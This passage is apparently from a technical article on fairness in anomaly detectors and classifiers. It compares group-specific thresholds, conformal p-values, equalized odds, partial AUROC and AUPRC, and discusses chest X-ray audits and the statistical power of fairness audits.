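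People who want equal error rates focus on those who turn out to be normal. With the hospital's 10% threshold, a healthy member of B is 11 times as likely to be flagged as a healthy member of A. Elzayn and Goldin describe this as a matter of horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated the same. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* shows that if a flag brings a fixed penalty, the gap in the average penalty for normal cases is the penalty times the FPR gap. If a bank froze flagged accounts for 30 days at the same error rates, honest customers would lose an average of 4.8 days in B and 0.4 days in A.

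Calibration is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. If 1% of group A and 10% of group B are anomalous, a score that gives every member of A 1% and every member of B 10% is perfectly calibrated in both groups. But this score uses nothing about a person except their group, so it doesn't distinguish between members of the same group, and calibration alone would be an odd definition of fairness.

Which side is right depends on the use. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that decision-makers tend to care more about equal PPV, and the people being judged more about equal error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes equal miss rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal FPRs for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold. These are sensible starting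 points, but false alarms in screening are also a serious problem when the second look is a biopsy.

According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that a developer can sometimes achieve both calibrated scores and equal error rates by enforcing calibration on the scores and equal error rates on the decisions made from them.

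For anomaly detectors, the available data often limit which meaning of comparable scores a developer can use. A developer who has only normal cases can check equal rarity but not equal evidence or equal probability.

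## Group-specific thresholds and rescaled scores

If one group's normal cases score too high, a developer can either give that group a higher threshold or lower its scores and keep one threshold for everyone. The two methods can flag exactly the same people.

### Moving the threshold or moving the scores

In the two-group example, A's scores average 0 for normal cases and 2 for anomalies, and B's average 1 and 3. Thresholds of 2 for A and 3 for B give both groups an FPR of 2.3% and a TPR of 50%. Subtracting 1 from every score in B and applying a threshold of 2 to everyone has the same effect, because a score is at least 3 exactly when the score minus 1 is at least 2. More generally, if *h_g* is a continuous, strictly increasing function that rescales the scores of group *g*, then

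$$h_g(S) \ge c \iff S \ge h_g^{-1}(c).$$

A shared threshold of *c* on the rescaled scores is therefore equivalent to a separate threshold for each group on the original scores. Conversely, subtracting each group's threshold from its scores turns any set of group-specific thresholds into a shared threshold of 0.

Rescaling the scores commits the developer to more than choosing one threshold per group, because it determines the groups' thresholds for every value of the shared threshold *c*. Multiplying B's scores by 2/3 and subtracting 1 from them both turn a 3 into a 2, so they give the same results at a shared threshold of 2. But if the user lowers the shared threshold to 1 after multiplying by 2/3, B's threshold on the original scores becomes 1.5, and the FPR is 31% in B and 16% in A.

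Subtracting 1 from B's scores moves the xAUCs from 0.760 and 0.983 to 0.921 each, and leaves each group's own AUROC as it was.

### Placement values

To equalize FPRs at every threshold, the developer can replace each score *s* with its placement value *u_g*(*s*), the share of normal cases in the person's own group that score at least *s*. Low placement values are the suspicious ones, so the user picks a cut-off α and flags everyone at or below it. Every group then has an FPR of α. To see why, assume that scores vary continuously, and let *t_g* be the score that a share α of the group's normal cases reach. A normal case has a placement value of α or less when it scores *t_g* or more, so

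$$P\big(u_g(S) \le \alpha \mid \text{normal},\, g\big) = P(S \ge t_g \mid \text{normal},\, g) = \alpha.$$

The proof doesn't depend on the score distribution or on other groups. If scores can tie, the FPR may be lower than α but never higher.

An anomaly's placement value is the share of normal cases in its group that outscore it, so when there are no ties, the group's AUROC is one minus the average placement value. In the eight-case example, the three anomalies have placement values of 0, 1/5 and 2/5, because none, one and two of the five normal cases outscore them. The average is 0.20, so the AUROC is 0.80. Both the placement values and the AUROC are the same in the second group, where every score is 3 points higher. A group's ROC curve is also the cumulative distribution of its placement values, since the TPR at an FPR of *f* is the share of anomalies with a placement value of *f* or less.

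### A ROC curve for separate thresholds

Janes and Pepe (2009), in *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy*, propose a summary that suits this policy, the covariate-adjusted ROC curve. A covariate is any characteristic that might affect the scores, such as a patient's sex, age or hospital. Their example is prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker for prostate cancer, adjusted for age. When the covariate is group membership, the curve is

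$$\mathrm{AROC}(f) = P\big(u_G(S) \le f \mid \text{anomaly}\big) = \sum_g a_g\,\mathrm{ROC}_g(f),$$

where *G* is the anomaly's own group and *a_g* is the share of all anomalies that belong to group *g*. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, explain that it equals the ROC curve a user gets by giving each group the threshold that produces an FPR of *f*.

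The area under this curve is the average of the groups' own AUROCs, weighted by their shares of the anomalies. In the two-group example it is 0.921, regardless of the groups' sizes and base rates. The pooled AUROC is 0.897 when the groups have equal sizes and base rates. Janes and colleagues make the same comparison with a hypothetical marker whose values are higher at one of two study centres. When the same share of patients had the disease at both centres, the pooled curve was too low. When 36% had it at one centre and 83% at the centre with higher values, the pooled curve was too high.

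The method also works for covariates that don't divide people into groups. Janes and colleagues used hearing test data from 5,056 newborns' ears, 4,907 of them unimpaired. They modeled the test results of unimpaired ears as a linear function of age and gender, then compared each impaired ear with unimpaired ears of babies of the same age and gender. With the FPR held at 20%, one test detected 35% of impaired ears and another 33%, a difference well within sampling error. Age and gender explained less than 1% of the variation among unimpaired ears, so there was little to adjust for.

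They advise against relying on the area under the curve, which is the probability that an anomaly outscores a normal case with the same covariate value, because clinicians don't have to decide which of two such people is ill. They prefer to report the TPR at a chosen FPR. The curve is also an average across groups, so it can hide poor performance in one of them. If B's anomalies had a mean score of 2 instead of 3, the groups' own AUROCs would be 0.921 and 0.760, and the adjusted area would be 0.841 if both groups had the same number of anomalies.

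### P-values from each group's normal cases

In practice, a developer has only a sample of each group's normal cases, and must estimate placement values from it. A conformal p-value does this with a guarantee that holds for samples of any size. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the method for a single population. Applied separately to each group, it has four steps:

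1. Train the detector on one set of normal cases.
2. Score a second set of normal cases, the calibration set, and sort them by group. Group *g* has *n_g* of them.
3. When a new person from group *g* arrives with a score of *s*, count the calibration cases in that group that score at least *s*. Add 1 to the count and divide by *n_g* + 1.
4. Flag the person if the result is α or less.

In symbols, the p-value is

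$$p_g(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i \in g : s_i \ge s\}}{n_g + 1}.$$

The added 1s count the new person as one more normal case. If the five normal cases in the eight-case example were the calibration set, a new score of 6.8 would have a p-value of 2/6, because one of the five has a higher score.

The guarantee is that a normal member of any group has a chance of at most α of being flagged. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give the proof. Suppose the new score and the *n_g* calibration scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the *n_g* + 1 ranks, so the p-value is equally likely to be 1/(*n_g* + 1), 2/(*n_g* + 1) and so on up to 1. The chance that it is α or less is

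$$\frac{\lfloor \alpha\,(n_g+1) \rfloor}{n_g+1} \le \alpha,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Ties can only make the p-value larger. The detector can be as bad as you like and the guarantee still holds, although a bad detector will catch few anomalies.

Exchangeability has to hold only within each group. It fails if the group's calibration scans come from an old machine and its new scans from another, or if the developer reuses training cases for calibration, since an autoencoder usually reconstructs its training cases better than new ones. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, normal scores were 25% larger in use than in calibration, and a 5% cut-off gave an FPR of about 10%. Giving more weight to the calibration cases that best matched the new data lowered the FPR to 4.5%.

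Hidden anomalies in the calibration set usually have the opposite effect. When 5% of the calibration cases were anomalies with high scores, the same cut-off gave an FPR of 0.9%. This means fewer false alarms, but it also makes anomalies harder to detect. If undiagnosed illness is more common in one group's calibration set, the detector will tend to miss more of that group's ill patients.

The main limitation is the number of normal cases in each group. With *n* of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so an FPR of 1% requires at least 99. With 98, the smallest p-value is 1/99, which is just above 1%. A 1% cut-off then flags nobody in the group, so the guarantee holds, but the detector misses every anomaly. With 150 normal cases, the same cut-off gives an FPR of 1/151, or about 0.7%.

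The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues note that the true FPR varies from set to set, following a beta distribution. With 99 normal cases and a cut-off of 1%, the FPR has a 14% chance of exceeding 2%. With 999 normal cases, that chance is under 1%. If two groups had 99 normal cases each, their FPRs would differ by about 1 percentage point on average, which is as large as the target.

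Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. These need more data than unadjusted ones. In one version, the smallest adjusted p-value falls to 1% only with about 460 normal cases.

Araz and Spannowsky show why checking p-values only overall is not enough. They search for new particles, and their groups are ranges of mass. In a simulation with six groups, p-values computed from one shared calibration set looked correct overall. But the average p-value for normal cases, which should be 0.5, ranged from 0.66 in the lowest-scoring group to 0.33 in the highest-scoring group. Calibrating each group separately brought all six averages to 0.5. They also warn that an analyst must define the groups before seeing the results, because drawing a group around an apparent excess voids the guarantee.

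A p-value of 1% doesn't mean that a flag has a 99% chance of being right. *Beyond Validity* (2026) points out that when a high share of flags are false, following them up wastes effort. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses the whole batch of p-values to set a cut-off that limits the expected share of false flags. Bates and colleagues prove that it works when all p-values share one calibration set. According to Araz and Spannowsky, nobody has shown that group-wise p-values have the property this proof relies on. One correction works without that property, but it makes the procedure about 7.5 times as strict for a batch of 1,000 cases.

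### When one group's anomalies are harder to detect

Separate thresholds can't make up for lost separation, but they can change who bears its cost. For the version of the example where B's anomalies average 2 instead of 3, the table compares a shared threshold with three ways of treating the groups differently:

| Policy | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | FPR in A | FPR in B | TPR in A | TPR in B |
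|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal xAUCs | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 50% | 31% |
| Equal FPRs | 2 | 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% | 16% |
| Equal FPRs and TPRs | 3.08, plus random flags | 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 16% | 16% |

If each group has 10,000 members and a base rate of 1%, raising B's threshold from 2 to 3 prevents about 1,350 false alarms but causes the detector to miss 34 more anomalies. That could be worthwhile if the detector blocks bank cards, but could do serious harm if it screens for a treatable cancer. A developer who looked only at normal cases would make the change without knowing about the additional missed anomalies.

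The xAUCs don't settle this either. Subtracting 1 from B's scores swaps the two xAUCs, 0.760 and 0.921, so the size of the gap doesn't change. Kallus and Zhou prove that rescaling to equalize TPRs also leaves an xAUC gap, as large as the gap between the groups' own AUROCs.

### Equalizing both error rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, show how to equalize both the FPR and the TPR across groups, a condition they call *equalized odds*. Each threshold puts a group at one point on its ROC curve. Equalized odds requires the groups to be at the same point, which is easy if their curves coincide. In the original two-group example, thresholds of 2 and 3 are enough.

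If the curves differ, they may cross only at a useless point or not at all. But a group can also reach points below its curve if the user makes some decisions at random. The user sets two thresholds for the group, flags everyone above the upper one and nobody below the lower one, and flags people in between with a fixed probability. The best results available to all groups at once lie on the lowest of their ROC curves at each FPR. (This assumes that the curves have no dents, which randomizing could also fill in.)

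When B's anomalies average 2, B's curve is lower everywhere, so the user has to make detection worse in A. The last row of the table does this by flagging everyone in A who scores at least 3.08 and a random 2.2% of the rest of A. About 95% of A's false alarms then come from the random flagging. Compared with the row above, A's TPR falls from 50% to 16%, and nobody in B is better off.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because poor accuracy in any group hurts the decision-maker, who then has a reason to improve the detector or collect better data for that group. This may work for a bank that loses money on every missed fraud. In a hospital, A's patients would suffer much of the harm while they waited for the improvement. Equalizing only the TPR avoids the problem, because it needs one ordinary threshold per group and no randomization.

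Randomized decisions are also hard to justify to the people they affect. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from lending. White applicants with credit scores of 25 and 49.5 have the same 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, although they are only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. The paper replaces the fixed probability with one that rises smoothly with the score, which removes the jumps but still leaves decisions partly to luck.

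Equalized odds also requires labelled anomalies from every group to locate the points on the ROC curves. A developer of an unsupervised detector may have no labelled anomalies, but placement values require only normal cases.

### Rescaling to equalize the xAUCs

Kallus and Zhou instead adjusted their COMPAS risk scores to bring the two xAUCs as close together as possible. They passed Black defendants' scores through an S-shaped increasing function and tuned its steepness. The chance that a white reoffender scored as riskier than a Black non-reoffender rose from about 0.60 to 0.72, and the chance that a Black reoffender scored as riskier than a white non-reoffender fell from 0.81 to 0.72. The pooled AUROC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730, and on the Framingham heart data it rose from 0.771 to 0.772.

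These losses look small partly because an increasing function can't change the order of two scores within a group. The function also changes what a score means, so the model is probably no longer well calibrated. Kallus and Zhou themselves warn that the setting may rule out such adjustments.

Equal xAUCs don't guarantee equal error rates, either. In the table, B has a higher FPR and a lower TPR than A when the xAUCs are equal. This is a compromise between the shared threshold and equal FPRs, but it would be hard to explain to anyone in B why it is the fair choice.

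### When nobody knows a person's group

All these corrections depend on information about each person's group, which, as Meissen and colleagues note, may be missing in retrospective studies.

One answer is to use group membership only in training, as FairOD does (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021). It starts from an ordinary autoencoder and adds two penalties. The first grows with the correlation between score and group, which pushes the groups towards equal flag rates. The second grows as the ranking of cases within each group departs from the ordinary autoencoder's ranking, with most weight on the highest scores. Without the second penalty, a detector could equalize flag rates by flagging cases at random.

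Shekhar and colleagues tested FairOD on six data sets, flagging the top 5% of scores. They report that its flag rates were on average nine times closer to parity than the ordinary autoencoder's, by their ratio measure, with about the same AUROC. When they removed the ranking penalty, flag rates stayed nearly equal on most data sets, but more of the original order was lost. Other teams later found less favourable results, and in one test on handwritten digits FairOD did no better than chance.

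FairOD can't fully replace separate thresholds. Because it doesn't see group membership when scoring, it can lower a group's scores only as far as other features reveal who belongs to that group. It also tries to keep the ordinary autoencoder's ranking within each group, so if the autoencoder ranks B's anomalies badly, FairOD will miss them too to the extent that it reproduces that ranking. The method of Xiao and colleagues, which maps every group's normal cases onto one distribution, also needs no group information after training.

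Another option is to predict the group. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), which looks for unusual objects in astronomical spectra, uses a classifier to predict each object's class, then computes the object's conformal p-value from calibration spectra with the same predicted class. The guarantee then covers the objects predicted to belong to a group rather than those that actually do.

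### Legal limits

Even when the user knows a person's group, the law may forbid using it. Shekhar and colleagues consider flagging the same top fraction of each group, which would meet most of their requirements. They reject it because it treats people differently by group, which they say is unlawful in areas such as employment and housing.

The clearest rule in the United States is the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, including by rescaling them, or to use different cut-off scores on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics, so separate thresholds for men and women would be legally risky. In Europe, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from processing data on ethnic origin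 or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, but it does not cover sex or age.

These rules don't ban group-specific thresholds in general. Doctors routinely use them. For example, the World Health Organization defines anaemia by a lower haemoglobin level in women than in men. A shared threshold can also be legally risky, since US employment law restricts tests that disproportionately screen out one group and aren't related to the job.

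Whether a shift is an error at all is a moral question that can't be settled from the scores. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which the best possible score is higher in one group by a constant amount. In the first, the score combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with one that only reveals the group, such as the language spoken at home. Removing the shift would end a kind of profiling. In the second, the score is a single feature, such as wealth, that directly determines the risk, and removing the shift would mean treating people with the same risk differently. The data on groups, outcomes and scores are identical in both situations, so no test based on them can distinguish the two. Developers need outside evidence, such as knowing that a group was rare in the training data.

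### Small and overlapping groups

Meissen and colleagues' objection about overlapping groups is serious because an FPR of 1% requires 99 normal cases from each group. If older Black women make up 0.5% of a hospital's normal patients, collecting 99 of them means sampling about 20,000 normal patients.

One response is to use data from other groups as well. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) moves each group's threshold part of the way towards the threshold for the whole population, and moves it further for smaller groups. The method was designed for predicting survey answers, but the same formula would work for anomaly scores. It makes small groups' thresholds more stable but loses the guarantee, and a very small group ends up close to the shared threshold that caused the problem. A regression like the one for newborns' hearing also pools information, but its accuracy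 depends on its assumption about how age and sex combine.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026), also about prediction rather than anomaly detection, proves exact guarantees for groups that don't overlap and treats overlapping groups as an extension. A simple, cautious rule for anomaly scores is to compute a person's p-value in each group they belong to and flag them only if all the p-values are α or less. A normal woman has at most an α chance of being flagged, because her p-value among women must be α or less, and the same reasoning holds for older patients and for Black patients. With two sexes, two age bands and two races, the rule needs six calibration groups instead of one for each of the eight combinations, and each group is much larger than a combination would be. The rule flags fewer anomalies than any one of the p-values would alone, and it doesn't equalize FPRs, since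 some groups' FPRs may be far below α.

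## What an average over all thresholds hides

Even if all groups have equal AUROCs and the same FPR, the detector may find far more anomalies in one group than in another. The AUROC averages the TPR with equal weight over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so half the weight falls on thresholds that flag more than half of all normal cases. Hardly anyone would use such thresholds. A bank that tolerates false alarms on 1% of honest payments, for example, would use a threshold at the far left of the ROC curve.

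### Equal areas, different curves

Suppose that normal cases in two groups, E and F, have the same scores, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. E's anomalies have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. F's anomalies have a mean of 4.47 and a standard deviation of 3. Both groups have an AUROC of 0.921, but their curves are different:

| FPR in both groups | Shared threshold | TPR in E | TPR in F |
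|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 76% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 83% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 86% |
| 22% | 0.77 | 89% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 98% | 93% |

F's anomalies have more varied scores than E's. Many score so high that almost any threshold would catch them, but 7% score below the average normal case, compared with 2% in E. F's ROC curve is well above E's at low FPRs, but E's is slightly above F's at FPRs over 22%, which is more than three-quarters of the axis, so the areas under the two curves are equal.

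The cross-group measures don't distinguish the groups here, because normal cases have the same score distribution in both. Both xAUCs are also 0.921, as are the sAUROCs, the gAUCs and the pooled AUROC. ABROCA, the area between the two curves, is 0.053, but it doesn't show which group is worse off at the threshold in use. If each group has 10,000 members and a base rate of 1%, a threshold of 2.33 misses 63 of E's 100 anomalies and 24 of F's.

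### What equal AUROCs guarantee

Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020) explain in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* that two continuous ROC curves with equal areas must meet somewhere between their ends, because if one ran above the other everywhere, its area would be larger. Equal areas don't determine where the curves meet. The meeting point corresponds to one shared threshold if both curves use the same normal cases, but it can correspond to two different thresholds if each curve uses its own group's normal cases, as it does for groups A and B.

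In one example, a bank lends to clients who score above a threshold, so the positive label means that a client will repay. Clients who default have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and good clients from either group are equally likely to outscore a defaulter. But at a threshold of 0.85, the bank rejects 30% of good clients in one group and 60% in the other. The two rates are equal only at a threshold of 0.72, where both are 20%. At that threshold, the bank would also lend to about a quarter of the clients who default, which it may not be able to afford.

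Vogel and colleagues therefore constrain the score at chosen points. Take the threshold *t* at which group *g* has an FPR of α, and compare the other group's FPR at the same threshold:

$$\Delta_{\text{normal}}(\alpha) = \mathrm{FPR}_h(t) - \alpha, \qquad \text{where } \mathrm{FPR}_g(t) = \alpha.$$

A second constraint does the same for TPRs. At a threshold of 2, A and B differ by 13.6 percentage points for normal cases and 34 for anomalies. At a threshold of 2.33, E and F differ by 0 and 39 points, respectively. Developers penalize these differences during training at the few values of α that matter to them.

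Constraints at a few points also limit the differences in between. If every chosen point is within ε, then no point is off by more than

$$\varepsilon + \frac{B + b}{2b} \times (\text{widest spacing between points}),$$

where *b* and *B* are the lowest and highest values of the score densities. This guarantee is loose. With densities between 0.5 and 2 and points 5 percentage points apart, it allows a difference of 12.5 points even when ε is 0.

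The method did better in practice than the guarantee suggests. On the COMPAS data, a constraint on areas made overall ranking error rates similar for Black and other non-reoffenders, but Black non-reoffenders still had slightly more errors among the top 25% of scores, where a judge might set the threshold for denying bail. Penalties at only two points, 1/8 and 1/4, made the groups' distributions nearly equal throughout that range. On US census data, the constraint on areas removed a bias against women overall but introduced a small one against men among the top scores. Penalties at the same two points fixed this too, though with a more noticeable loss of ranking accuracy.

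A developer without labelled anomalies can apply only the constraint on normal cases. That constraint already holds for E and F at every threshold, so applying it would change nothing.

### Partial AUROC

A partial AUROC is a compromise between using one threshold and using all of them. It is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR, often 10%. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* explains that this area is also a probability involving only the normal cases in the chosen range. In the eight-case example, an FPR limit of 2/5 includes only the two highest-scoring normal cases, at 7.4 and 5.0. One of the three anomalies outscores the first and two outscore the second, so the columns are 1/3 and 2/3 high and the partial area is 0.20.

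The largest possible area up to an FPR of β is β, and random scores give β²/2, so the raw figure is hard to read. McClish proposed a standard rescaling, which *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* gives as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{pAUC} - \beta^2/2}{\beta - \beta^2/2}\right).$$

The rescaled partial AUROC is 1 for perfect scores and 0.5 for scores no better than chance, whatever the FPR range. Limiting the FPR to at most 10% reveals a difference between E and F that the full AUROC concealed. The average TPR over that range is 59% in E and 81% in F, and the rescaled partial AUROCs are 0.79 and 0.90.

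The user still has to choose the FPR range, and the choice can change the conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes McClish's comparison of one reader's CT examinations with and without the patient's clinical history. The two ROC curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

*FairPOT* sets the range by the top share of scores instead of by FPR. If 3% of patients have a disease, doctors may find it easier to say that they care about the top 10% of scores than to name an FPR. The paper counts only pairs in which both the anomaly and the normal case fall in that top share, and defines a partial xAUC in the same way. This has a serious drawback for fairness audits, because anomalies below the cut-off are ignored. If one of a group's 100 anomalies ranks first and the other 99 fall below the cut-off,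 the group's partial AUROC is 1.

Restricting the range doesn't solve the problem of shifted scores either. A and B have identical curves, so their partial AUROCs are identical at any FPR limit. The DCASE contest for faulty machine sounds avoids this by computing a single partial AUROC, up to an FPR of 10%, for both domains together (*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*, 2025). A shift lowers the pooled figure, but the figure doesn't show which domain caused the drop. It also depends mainly on the domain with the higher scores. If A and B were pooled this way, 87% of the normal cases in the range would come from B.

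### When anomalies are rare

None of the ROC-based measures shows the precision, the share of flags that are correct. It falls quickly as anomalies become rarer, as groups A and B show at a threshold of 2:

| Base rate in both groups | Precision in A | Precision in B | AUROC in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 37% | 0.921 |
| 1% | 18% | 5% | 0.921 |
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.921 |

In the last row, a reviewer would have to check about 46 flags in A to find one anomaly, and about 189 in B.

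Many researchers therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against TPR. It does separate E from F. At a base rate of 1%, it is about 0.27 in E and 0.75 in F, because F has many anomalies at the very top.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show exactly how the two measures differ. If *t* is the score of a randomly chosen anomaly and *p* is the base rate, then

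$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - E\big[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \mathrm{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-p)\,E\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(S > t)}\right].$$

The AUPRC divides the FPR at each threshold *t* by the share of all cases that score above *t*. That share is small at high thresholds, so mistakes among the highest-scoring cases count for more.

In the eight-case example, the normal case at 7.4 ranks just above the anomaly at 6.8, and the normal case at 5.0 ranks just above the anomaly at 4.2. Fixing either mistake by swapping the two cases raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87. But fixing the upper mistake raises average precision, a common estimate of the AUPRC, from 0.76 to 0.87, while fixing the lower one raises it only to 0.81.

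Giving extra weight to mistakes among the highest scores makes sense when false alarms do a lot of harm, but it can disadvantage a group with a low base rate. If scores are calibrated, that group's members mostly have low scores, so few of the mistakes near the top involve them. McDermott and colleagues prove that as the group's base rate approaches zero, the single fix that would raise the AUPRC most almost certainly involves only members of the other group.

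They then simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. At each step, they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 ways and kept the best result. Both groups' AUROCs rose together when they judged the results by AUROC, but the AUROC of the group with the lower base rate fell when they judged by AUPRC. On four real data sets, selecting models by AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate where base rates differed most, but the results were mixed where base rates were similar.

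The theorem assumes calibrated scores, which anomaly detectors rarely produce. The same mechanism probably applies to them whenever one group has most of the highest scores. At a base rate of 1% in both groups, B makes up 88% of the top 5% of scores. A developer who chose between detectors by pooled AUPRC would mostly favor those that improve on B, although A has just as many anomalies.

### Chest X-rays at the chosen threshold

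Two July 2026 studies of supervised classifiers show how much depends on the threshold in practice. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, trained networks to label chest X-rays with many findings, some of them rare. They first set each finding's threshold to balance precision and TPR. Then they changed only the thresholds for rare findings, to catch as many cases as possible in the worst-off group while keeping precision at 5% or more. The scores stayed the same, so every measure of ranking did too.

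On MIMIC-CXR, with 78,946 test images, the share of rare findings that the model missed changed as follows:

| Patients | Missed, original thresholds | Missed, new thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 74% |
| Worst-off sex | 91% | 80% |
| Worst-off age group | 98% | 87% |
| Worst-off racial group | 95% | 88% |
| Worst-off insurance group | 90% | 82% |

Every row improved, but the worst-off groups improved less than patients overall. The gap between the worst-off racial group and the overall figure grew from 8 to 14 percentage points. With the new thresholds, the model also reported more rare findings, 19.3 per 100 images instead of 6.4. Requiring 10% precision instead kept the number at 7.1, but the model then missed 81% of rare findings.

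The improvement looked much larger on VinDr-CXR, a smaller collection, where the miss rate fell from 47% to 27% overall and from 63% to 13% in the worst-off age group. These figures are unreliable because the test set has only 56 positive labels for rare findings, and one finding has only three. After the improvement, the worst-off age group appears to have a lower miss rate than patients overall, presumably because age is missing for 69% of the images and the two figures cover different patients.

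Pham and colleagues measure ranking by average precision, not AUROC. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, report AUROCs and error rates for a pneumonia classifier with one threshold for both sexes. They tested it on 250 X-rays with pneumonia and 250 without from each sex, before and after changes to the training meant to make it fairer:

| | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
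|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.837 | 0.878 | 0.851 |
| Pneumonia cases found | 205 | 200 | 215 | 201 |
| False alarms | 55 | 73 | 63 | 69 |

Before the changes to training, the AUROC gap was 0.045, which could reflect a difference in false alarms, in missed cases or in both. At the chosen threshold, the groups differed almost entirely in false alarms. The changes shrank the AUROC gap to 0.026 and the gap in false alarms from 18 to 6, but mostly by giving men eight more false alarms. The gap in pneumonia cases found grew from 5 to 14. An auditor who followed only the AUROC gap would have recorded an improvement and missed this trade-off. However, the new gap in TPR could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 12.2 percentage points.

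Half of these X-rays show pneumonia, so the test makes flags look more reliable than they would be in most clinics. In the original model, 79% of flags were correct for men and 73% for women. If 5% of the X-rays showed pneumonia and the error rates stayed the same, those figures would be 16% and 13%.

### How much of a gap is chance

Error rates at one threshold are closer to what users care about, but they are also noisier than an AUROC, which draws on the whole ranking. For the AUROC, Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives a widely used approximation. With *m* anomalies, *n* normal cases and an AUROC of *A*, the standard error is

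$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (n-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{mn}}.$$

With 20 anomalies, 200 normal cases and an AUROC of 0.92, the standard error is 0.042, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.84 to 1. Collecting 2,000 normal cases instead of 200 leaves the standard error at 0.042, because the number of anomalies limits the precision. Collecting 80 anomalies instead of 20 halves it.

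If two groups each have 20 anomalies and 200 normal cases, their AUROCs must differ by about 0.12 before the gap is statistically significant. The TPR at one threshold is even less precise. With 20 anomalies and a true TPR of 50%, its standard error is 11 percentage points. A group's sAUROC is more precise because it uses anomalies from all groups. With 200 anomalies in the whole population, the standard error formula for AUROC gives 0.014.

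Many audits leave such figures out. In the 2025 preprint of their review, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos and colleagues identify gaps in how researchers quantify uncertainty. They also criticise overreliance on threshold-dependent measures. That criticism is fair when the threshold is arbitrary, but not when a hospital has already chosen it.

ABROCA also can't be negative, so sampling noise makes it positive even when two groups have identical true curves. Their curves will differ slightly in any sample, and every difference adds to ABROCA, whichever curve is higher. In an ordinary AUROC gap, differences in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

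Borchers and Baker measured the effect by simulating two groups with identical true ROC curves and a true AUROC of 0.80. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, 97.5% of the values were above roughly 0.03, so anyone who took them at face value would nearly always conclude that the groups differed. Chance values were even higher when one group or one true label made up 90% of the data. With 500 test cases, the true ABROCA of 0.053 for E and F would be hard to distinguish from noise.

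The main reason for using ABROCA is to find differences between ROC curves with similar areas. These curves are also the most likely to cross by chance, which undermines this use.

Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposes shuffling the group labels many times, recomputing ABROCA each time, and checking how often the shuffled value exceeds the real one. This gives a valid comparison with chance, but it can't make up for a lack of data. In simulations with 1,000 test cases split evenly between the groups, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true AUROCs were at least 0.1 apart. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 cases were far too few. The simulations had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so an audit with 1% anomalies would need many more cases.

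### What an audit of a small group can detect

A finding of no significant difference can mean that the groups fare equally or that the auditor had too few cases to detect a difference. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, studied this problem with simulated patients, for whom they knew the truth. They audited models for 16 diseases and compared groups defined by 15 characteristics, such as income, race and age. They measured the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap.

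The size of a gap was a poor guide to whether it was significant. The gap by race averaged 27 percentage points but was significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases, while the gap by food security averaged 19 points and was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine positive cases, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group. The gap by age was 11 points and never significant, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more.

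Roy and colleagues estimate this smallest detectable gap as

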